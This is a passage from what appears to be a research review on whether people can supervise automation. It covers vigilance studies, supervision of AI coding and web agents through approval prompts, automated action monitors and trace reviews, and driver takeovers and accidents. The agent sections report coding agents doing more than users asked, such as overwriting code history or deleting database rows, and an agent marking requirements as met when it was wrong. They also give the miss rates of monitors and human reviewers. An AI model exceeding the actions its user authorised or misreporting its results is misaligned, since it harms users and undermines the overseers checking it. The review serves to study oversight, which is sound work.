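The studies differ in participants, task and type of failure, so we can't tell which difference explains why their results disagree. *Novices as models of expert operators* argues, based on work at a US nuclear regulator's test facility, that students can stand in for licensed operators in studies meant to find workload problems. This may not hold for recovery from an unfamiliar failure, where years of knowledge about the plant should help most.

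Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to the critique. Their later article, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), uses three aviation safety events to argue against defining automation failure too narrowly. A theory that covers only broken automation would leave out accidents like the Asiana crash, in which the autothrottle still worked.

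Wickens and colleagues are right that the valve experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. But designers cannot use a meta-analysis of mostly student experiments to predict how professional crews will perform, which is Jamieson and Skraaning's larger point.

### What helps the person on watch

Driver monitoring does change where people look. In the Volvo study, 11 of the 30 drivers without reminders had glances away of more than eight seconds, compared with none of the 16 drivers who got reminders in the second experiment. The median share of glances away that lasted over two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. These 16 drivers also had better instructions, so the reminders may not explain the whole difference. The effect of such a system will depend on how distracted drivers are without it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta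 and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on that distraction as mixed.

Shortening watches is an old remedy. When Mackworth had people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they roughly maintained their performance from the first half hour. A control room with enough staff can easily adopt this schedule, but it is useless to a lone driver, who has no one to take over.

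Planted failures change what searchers expect. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to make people report rare targets more readily, and most failed. A short burst of pictures with many targets and immediate feedback did work, and searchers then kept a better cut-off for reporting a target when targets became rare again. In a similar study of automation by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who had met wrong diagnoses from a decision aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could be wrong, though some still followed a false diagnosis.

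The Volvo study suggests that seeing one failure may not prepare people for a different kind. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. An organisation that plants errors for its reviewers would therefore need to plant many kinds, including some very different from recent ones.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested something close to Bainbridge's advice to give operators a period of manual control. They handed the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and those people noticed more automation failures afterwards. Operators go without the machine's help for those ten minutes, which is a small loss if manual work is safe.

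Designers can also show people more of what the automation is doing. In a talk for NASA, Wickens named this transparency as a way to reduce the harm from highly automated systems. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three simulator studies with licensed nuclear crews. Transparency appeared to improve performance in the first two, where it covered devices such as controllers and interlocks in individual parts of the plant. The claim of a benefit does not extend to the third study, the one most like an AI agent, in which software took over plant procedures and had its own displays.

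### What would settle it

Laboratory experiments may overstate or understate how often real operators miss failures. They may overstate it because a professional crew has a stake in the result, colleagues, and knowledge of the process that might hint at trouble, while a student watching a dial has none of these. They may understate it because signals in Mackworth's experiments came every two and a half minutes on average. An operator who has seen no serious failure in five years has had far longer to learn not to expect one, which no two-hour experiment can reproduce. Laboratory results are good evidence about causes and remedies, but we can't use them to predict what share of failures a particular crew will miss.

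To settle the dispute over the lumberjack effect, researchers would need to vary the degree of automation and the kind of failure separately. They would give one group of professional crews software that only analyses the state of the plant, a second group software that recommends each step, and a third group software that carries out the steps. Within each group, some crews would face a broken valve while the software works, and others would face software that takes or recommends a wrong step with high confidence. The researchers would measure routine performance, recovery and knowledge of the plant's current state, and would repeat the experiment with students. If more automation hurts professionals only when the software is wrong, Wickens and colleagues are right that a broken valve does not test for the effect. If it hurts only the students, Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the effect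 does not extend to professionals doing complex work.

The obstacle is finding enough crews, because a first failure can surprise a crew only once, so each crew gives one result. Suppose 20% of crews miss the failure with low automation and 40% miss it with high automation. Researchers would need about 80 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. By Wickens and colleagues' count, the nuclear study had eight crews in each condition, although it tested every crew repeatedly. No laboratory can hire hundreds of licensed crews, but operators already return to simulators for regular training. Regulators could arrange for one unannounced software error in those sessions, across many plants, and collect the results over a few years.

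## Can people supervise AI agents?

A coding agent may ask its supervisor for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, so the supervisor rarely has the long quiet stretches common in a control room. Nearly all the requests are harmless, and the supervisor has to notice the rare one that isn't. Several studies published in 2026 measured how well people do this and how well they judge an agent's finished work.

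### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally showed an approval prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people who answer these prompts with "auto mode", in which an AI model allows or blocks actions instead.

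A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

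The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one side blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to work out the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The last column shows that people rarely caught what the check missed. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them, or about 5%. If either the check or a tester could have vetoed a command, together they would have blocked 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. Approving every action by hand would therefore have added almost nothing. People might add more if they saw only a few prompts, selected for their risk, but the experiment did not test that.

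Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. The check's rate did not change. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Tiredness also can't explain why testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

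The testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work. The code was not theirs, and a command that wiped the test environment would have had no consequences for them. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result, since an agent that doesn't wait for approval can work for hours. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures how often agents exceed their instructions, criticises vendors' self-tests for covering one agent on a closed set of cases. Still, the gap is probably too large for a biased choice of commands to explain all of it. Even if the check had blocked only half of the commands, it would have blocked more than three times as many as the testers did.

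### How often the check blocks something safe

To interpret the 89%, we need to know how often the check blocks safe commands, because a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this experiment. The comparison with the testers doesn't include that rate for the check or the testers. Wrong blocks can also make people less safe. Users who get tired of them may turn the guardrail off or grant broader permissions, as *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out.

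Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list of actions that need no check, such as reading files, and a rule that lets the agent edit files inside the project folder. Most other actions, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), go to an AI model for checking. The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again and reasons at more length before the final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

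On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick step alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions is wrongly blocked about four times. Each time, it usually just has to retry, because it receives the reason for the block and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

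The full check wrongly blocked fewer actions than the quick step but missed more dangerous ones. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to do more than the user wanted. The quick step missed 6.6% of them and the full check missed 17%. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

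Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch some of these mistakes. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

Outside researchers measured a higher rate of wrong blocks than Anthropic did. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with a different model as the checker, and it blocked a command in 3.9% of 102 safe tasks. This rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which counts single actions rather than tasks. The checker also missed most of the harm hidden inside scripts, because it read only the command, which doesn't show what a script will do.

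OpenAI built a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an agent that works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs a review only for actions outside it. In their illustration of 10,000 actions from internal use, 720 needed a review and the automated reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and asked the user about the other three, so people had to answer three requests instead of 720.

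The OpenAI reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. Some of the other 0.9% were rightly blocked, since users approve some requests without understanding them. The reviewer also blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did too much. OpenAI, too, was testing its own product, and it did not compare the reviewer with people shown the same cases.

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of approval prompts, so in ordinary use they wrongly refuse at most about 3% of the safe ones. The automated check also seems to block few safe actions, so its advantage over the testers doesn't just come from blocking more actions, safe and unsafe alike.

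### What users do about the prompts

Nearly all the prompts are for safe actions, so people could approve 97% of them without being careless. Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Without an automated check, many users would therefore probably have had no check at all.

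Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. An unrequested action at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

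These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment. They are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm is in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have chosen differently. Users' own rules may also explain part of the gap, because they let many commands run without a prompt in manual mode, while auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules.

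By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Even before the default changed, heavy users of Claude Code had moved away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

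Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users are still supervising, and a law that required approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

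That may be right, but not every interruption catches a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had the help they needed or because they wanted to do the next step themselves. The data do not show how many serious errors the interruptions stopped or how many went unnoticed.

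The experienced users may also have worked differently from the start, rather than changing with practice. The figures cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions was a heavy user, averaging about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

People are less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. An AI model made these estimates and sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower.

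An agent can direct some attention to where it is needed by asking questions, but it won't ask when it is wrong and confident. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

### Programmers who checked the code and missed the fault

A sequence of actions can look harmless and still produce bad code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice. Each of 36 participants with at least basic Python skills had a coding agent write the code for six short programming tasks. They could read, edit and run the code, or question the agent. The code had to pass hidden automatic tests before they could submit it.

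The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

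In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant tried to check the code beyond running the required tests, but often in a way that could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and a refund of the same size would, because the total should be zero.

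In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those, they did not see what the evidence meant, and in four others they understood the problem but failed to fix it.

Skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. People who often handed work to AI agents did no better than others. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

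A visible failure may have made people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a task that had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, people who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who had not (40% compared with 39%).

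Feedback looked more promising. After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. More of their checks tested something that mattered in that task, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. If feedback explains the rest, a company could get some of the same benefit by telling its reviewers which errors they missed.

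The 39% is not a general rate for AI-written code. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but 8% of those in another task, where the agent's code merged two gym classes because one started just as the other ended. The tasks were also short and had no consequences outside the laboratory, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort.

### Reading the agent's record of its work

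Programmers can at least run the code an agent writes, but someone who asks an agent to research a question on the web usually gets an answer and a trace, a record of the agent's steps with its explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using traces from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

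In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, in six of those, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Participants also found the traces long and repetitive.

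The second study tested three shorter summaries of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different questions, which could account for the differences.

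When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can open the right page on the right website and still read the wrong price, and a summary of its steps doesn't show this kind of error.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

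The averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants who recognised a wrong answer were faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

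A possible reason is that the checklist put a green tick beside every requirement the agent reported it had met, even when the agent was mistaken. The study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but it shows why designers should not treat users' confidence as evidence that a review screen works.

### Actions, plans and results

People seem to be worst at reviewing single actions. An approval prompt interrupts their work, often shows only a line of code, and usually concerns something safe. An automated check can apply the same scrutiny to every prompt, so it is well suited to routine actions.

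Users pay much more attention to plans than to approval prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of the approval prompts. Plans come up less often, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent. If the checkout agent plans to return to the previous release, an engineer can object that the new release changed how the database stores orders.

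But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have had a new idea, rather than because they caught an error. None of these studies put a dangerous step into a plan to see who would notice it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. A plan also leaves out choices that come up later, such as what to do when a website doesn't list a child's ticket price.

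People caught a larger share of errors in results than in single actions. They caught 39% of the silent defects and 13 of the 24 wrong answers in the last trace study, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The comparison is not fair, because the people who judged results had several minutes for each one, and in the trace study they knew that their job was to decide whether the answer was correct. Errors were also common in both studies, and a reviewer who rarely sees one would probably do worse.

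Reviewing results also comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as the agent sending a password to a public website. And there may be too many results to review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee.

The most sensible division on this evidence is for people to approve the plan and decide on the few actions that would be serious and hard to reverse, while an automated check screens routine actions. People would then test the result in a way that fits the task, as with the charge and refund of the same size. Each part has some support, but none of these studies tested the whole arrangement.

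### What an independent field trial would measure

Researchers independent of the vendor would need to run the trial with developers working on their own projects. They would randomly assign the developers to different forms of supervision for several weeks. One group would approve every action, another would rely on the automated check, and a third would use the check but also approve plans and high-risk actions. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the flagged sessions, where users chose their own mode.

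The researchers would plant errors, as in the studies above, to measure what each group catches. They would choose the dangerous commands, including some that look harmless, and make sure that none could run. They would also plant faulty plans and silent defects and, before the code reached customers, remove any that developers missed. They would randomize when each error appeared, so that differences between fast and slow workers could not cause a fall in detection over a session. Developers would have to agree to this in advance, which might make them more watchful, so the planted errors would have to be rare.

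For every group, the trial should report:

- the share of planted errors that someone or something stopped, separately for actions, plans and results
- the share of safe actions blocked, by people as well as by the automated check
- serious harm from real errors, and whether anyone could reverse it
- the time people spent on supervision
- how often they turned the protection off or wrote rules to get around it
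- for each interruption, whether it prevented a mistake.

A trial of planted commands could be fairly small. Suppose each developer sees one planted command, and developers catch 14% of them when asked to approve every action and 28% when asked to approve only high-risk actions. About 130 developers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Real harm is much harder to measure because it is rare. If it occurs in one session in 1,000 and a better design halves the rate, researchers would need about 47,000 sessions in each group. Only a vendor or a very large employer has that many, so outside researchers would need access to its records and the right to publish whatever they found.

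## Can people take back control in time, and with the skill it needs?

Someone who notices that an automated system is in trouble still has to take over and do the job. Researchers have studied these handoffs most closely in cars, where a person may have only seconds. Accident investigators have reconstructed several failed handoffs in the air and on the road. There is less research on whether people who rely on automation keep the skills they would need to take over.

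### The steps of a handoff

Suppose a level 3 car is driving along a motorway while the person behind the wheel reads a magazine. Roadworks close the lane ahead, which the car is not designed to handle, so it sounds a chime. The person then has to:

1. notice the chime
2. look at the road, the mirrors and the dashboard
3. understand that the lane is closing and that a lorry is coming up in the next one
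4. decide whether to brake or change lanes
5. act, by steering or pressing a pedal
6. stabilise the car, so that it holds its lane and a suitable speed.

The steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking at the magazine. Most studies measure takeover time from the request to the fifth step, the driver's first real input, which many define as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A short takeover time therefore shows that the driver acted quickly, but not that the driver knew why or that the car was under control afterwards.

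### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

Much of the spread in takeover times comes from how much time the drivers had. The longest average is from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so nobody had a reason to hurry. In experiments that compared a short time limit with a longer one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds more under the longer limit. Zhang and colleagues think takeover time often reflects how quickly drivers want to respond rather than how quickly they can. A driver with time to spare adjusts the seat and checks the mirrors before taking over.

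Other differences are easier to act on. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time. Drivers also took over about 1.4 seconds faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual signal, though only a few studies compared them. Age had no consistent effect.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied handoffs with no emergency, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In a simulated car travelling at 70 mph, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers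 who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

Eriksson and Stanton warn designers against planning for the average driver. Their warning also applies to the 2.72-second average, because crashes depend on the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driver who has fallen asleep, and say their analysis cannot support conclusions about how likely crashes are or how much time is safe. The analysis also leaves out people who did not respond at all, because they have no takeover time to average.

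Takeover times are shorter in real cars than in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Many of the drivers were probably test drivers paid to watch the road, so a customer who is reading may well be slower.

### Why hands reach the wheel before the driver understands the road

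Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured the third step separately. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and estimated each one's speed relative to their own. They placed the cars better after longer clips, but improved little beyond somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

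The table lists these results alongside times from simulator studies that Lu and colleagues cite. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 130 km/h.

| What the driver has done | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked away from the other task | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 54 m |
| Checked a mirror | About 3 s | 108 m |
| Worked out where the other cars are | 7–12 s | 253–433 m |
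| Judged their relative speeds | 20 s or more | 722 m or more |
| Fully steadied the car | Up to 20–40 s | Up to 722–1,444 m |

Liang and colleagues report that the time people need to get physically ready to drive, for example by reaching for the wheel, changes little from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. Understanding the traffic, however, takes several glances in different directions. A driver can see where a car is in one glance, but has to look again a moment later to judge its speed, and can see the cars behind only in the mirrors.

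The task probably takes less time on the road than in the clips, because a driver who needs to know whether the left lane is clear does not have to remember the positions of six cars. But the participants were already looking at the screen when each clip began, so their times don't include looking back at the road.

A British simulator study shows that people can take over from a self-driving car before they understand the situation. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) covers 97 people at two universities who took over after activities such as watching a film, playing Tetris or reading. Individual takeover times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds, and participants rarely checked their mirrors. At University College London, over 90% put the magazine away completely, but only 12% did so with a handheld phone, and many drove off with the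 game still playing.

The study also tested whether people understood why they were being asked to take over. They had to slow down for roadworks signs in one scenario and speed up after a traffic jam cleared in the other. At one site 16.6% never reached the right speed, and at the other 10.4% didn't. The simulator or vague instructions may have confused some of them, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. They suggest that the car should explain why it is handing over.

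The same advice suits AI agents, whose handoffs are usually slower. Suppose the checkout agent stops halfway through a rollback and wakes the engineer. She can type a command within a minute of opening her laptop, just as a driver can grab the wheel. But she does not yet know which release each server is running, and a second rollback could make things worse. The agent should send her a list of what it has changed, what it has left undone and why it stopped.

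### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep their lane without a driver's supervision, at speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand before it begins to stop by itself.

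At 130 km/h, a car covers 130 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 36.1 metres per second, or about 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Under the regulation, it should then brake at no more than 4 m/s² in most cases, and at that rate it needs another 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres to stop. From the first warning to standstill, the car travels about 524 metres.

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough that it can still stop before it gets there. If a load falls off a lorry 200 metres ahead without warning, the car has to alert the driver at once, but it will reach the load in under 6 seconds. By then, the average driver in the table has hands on the wheel and has checked a mirror but has not worked out where the other cars are. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve when a collision is imminent, whether or not the driver has responded.

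Even a level 3 car can stop itself if the driver doesn't take over, so the person is not the only fallback. This matters because some drivers will always be late. If 1 handoff in 100 takes longer than 10 seconds and a fleet makes a million handoffs a year, its cars will begin to stop on motorways 10,000 times a year with nobody driving. A car that can change lanes may reach the hard shoulder, but otherwise it stops in its own lane with its hazard lights on.

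A longer warning would help slow drivers, up to a point. To give 20 seconds' notice of an obstacle at 130 km/h, the car would have to detect it from 722 metres away. Liang and colleagues also found that very early requests can be counterproductive, because drivers may take them for false alarms. They propose a flexible warning time, with the car predicting how long the driver needs in the current traffic and adding a margin. The idea is promising, but the prediction has to be right for sleepy drivers, who are the hardest to predict.

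The regulation requires the car to check one of the steps between the chime and the first movement. During a transition demand, a driver who takes hold of the wheel gets control only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of gaze. This verifies that the driver is looking, but the Volvo track experiments showed that a driver can look straight at an obstacle and still expect the car to deal with it.

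### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against pilot error. According to the investigators' report, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying then moved the stick from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within 10 seconds. The investigators attributed these excessive movements to startle and emotional shock.

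The aircraft climbed and lost speed. According to FlightGlobal, a stall warning sounded 46 seconds after the airspeed readings failed, and two seconds later the aircraft was fully stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The pilots never recognised the stall. To recover, they needed to lower the nose and keep it down. The aircraft hit the water a little over four minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

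These pilots noticed the handoff immediately and acted within seconds, so they passed the test that takeover studies use. They also had far more time than any driver has. But they did not understand the situation, and their hurried first actions made it harder to understand. Neither pilot called for the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed, which has pilots hold a known pitch and engine setting while they work out what is wrong.

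Design and training contributed. The cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, which would have revealed the stall. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected it. The warning started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger the alarm. AVweb reports that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

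### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to monitor the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it did not warn the operator during that second.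 The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from her.

No one can take over in 0.2 seconds, so the operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. The operator was looking at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

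The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and the previous autumn it had removed the second employee from its test cars. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

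### Recent crashes with hands-free driving

Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed on motorways, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at motorway speed.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver did not respond to a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The NTSB thought the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and had relied too much on the automation. In Philadelphia, where two people died, the driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was driving about 27 mph over the limit through a work zone. The NTSB also faulted Ford because the hands-free system allowed that speed. Collision Repair Mag reports that the board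 found Ford's driver monitoring did not effectively limit distraction in either case.

The Philadelphia crash is weak evidence about the effect of automation alone, since a drunk, speeding driver with a phone might have hit those cars anyway. The San Antonio crash is closer to a pure failure of supervision. The car issued no takeover request, so the handoff depended on the driver noticing a stopped vehicle that the system had not dealt with.

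| Accident | Did the person watch? | Did the person understand? | What was wrong with the design? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air France 447 | Yes | No, the crew never recognised the stall | No direct display of angle of attack; a warning that stopped during the stall |
| Tempe | No | Too late to matter | Software that did not expect the pedestrian; an alert 0.2 s before impact |
| San Antonio | No | Too late to matter | Monitoring that did not stop the distraction |
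| Philadelphia | No, and alcohol impaired the driver | Too late to matter | The same monitoring; a system that permitted speeding |

These failures need different remedies. A better camera might have made the driver in San Antonio look up, but it would not have helped the Air France pilots, who were already staring at their instruments. They needed clearer information and practice with that kind of failure. In Tempe, an alert at the software's first sign of trouble, 5.6 seconds before the crash, might have been enough for a good driver. Alerting that early would also have produced many false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid when it added the one-second wait. The NTSB has now asked the US government for performance standards for partly automated cars, and has called for better detection of distracted drivers.

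### Why Mercedes and BMW dropped level 3

In early 2026, the two German carmakers that sold level 3 systems withdrew them. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW left its system out of the updated 7 Series, and that Mercedes had already done the same with the S-Class. Both systems worked only on motorways, BMW's at up to 60 km/h and Mercedes's at up to 95 km/h.

Neither BMW nor Mercedes is reported to have said that it dropped Level 3 automated driving because handoffs do not work. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, and heise attributes Mercedes' decision to a lack of interest. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* adds that the technology needed expensive laser sensors and was usable in few situations. BMW charged €6,000 for a system that drove only in slow traffic. The departure may not be permanent, since Autohaus' *Autonome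 Auto-Zukunft* still described it as "for now" in November 2026.

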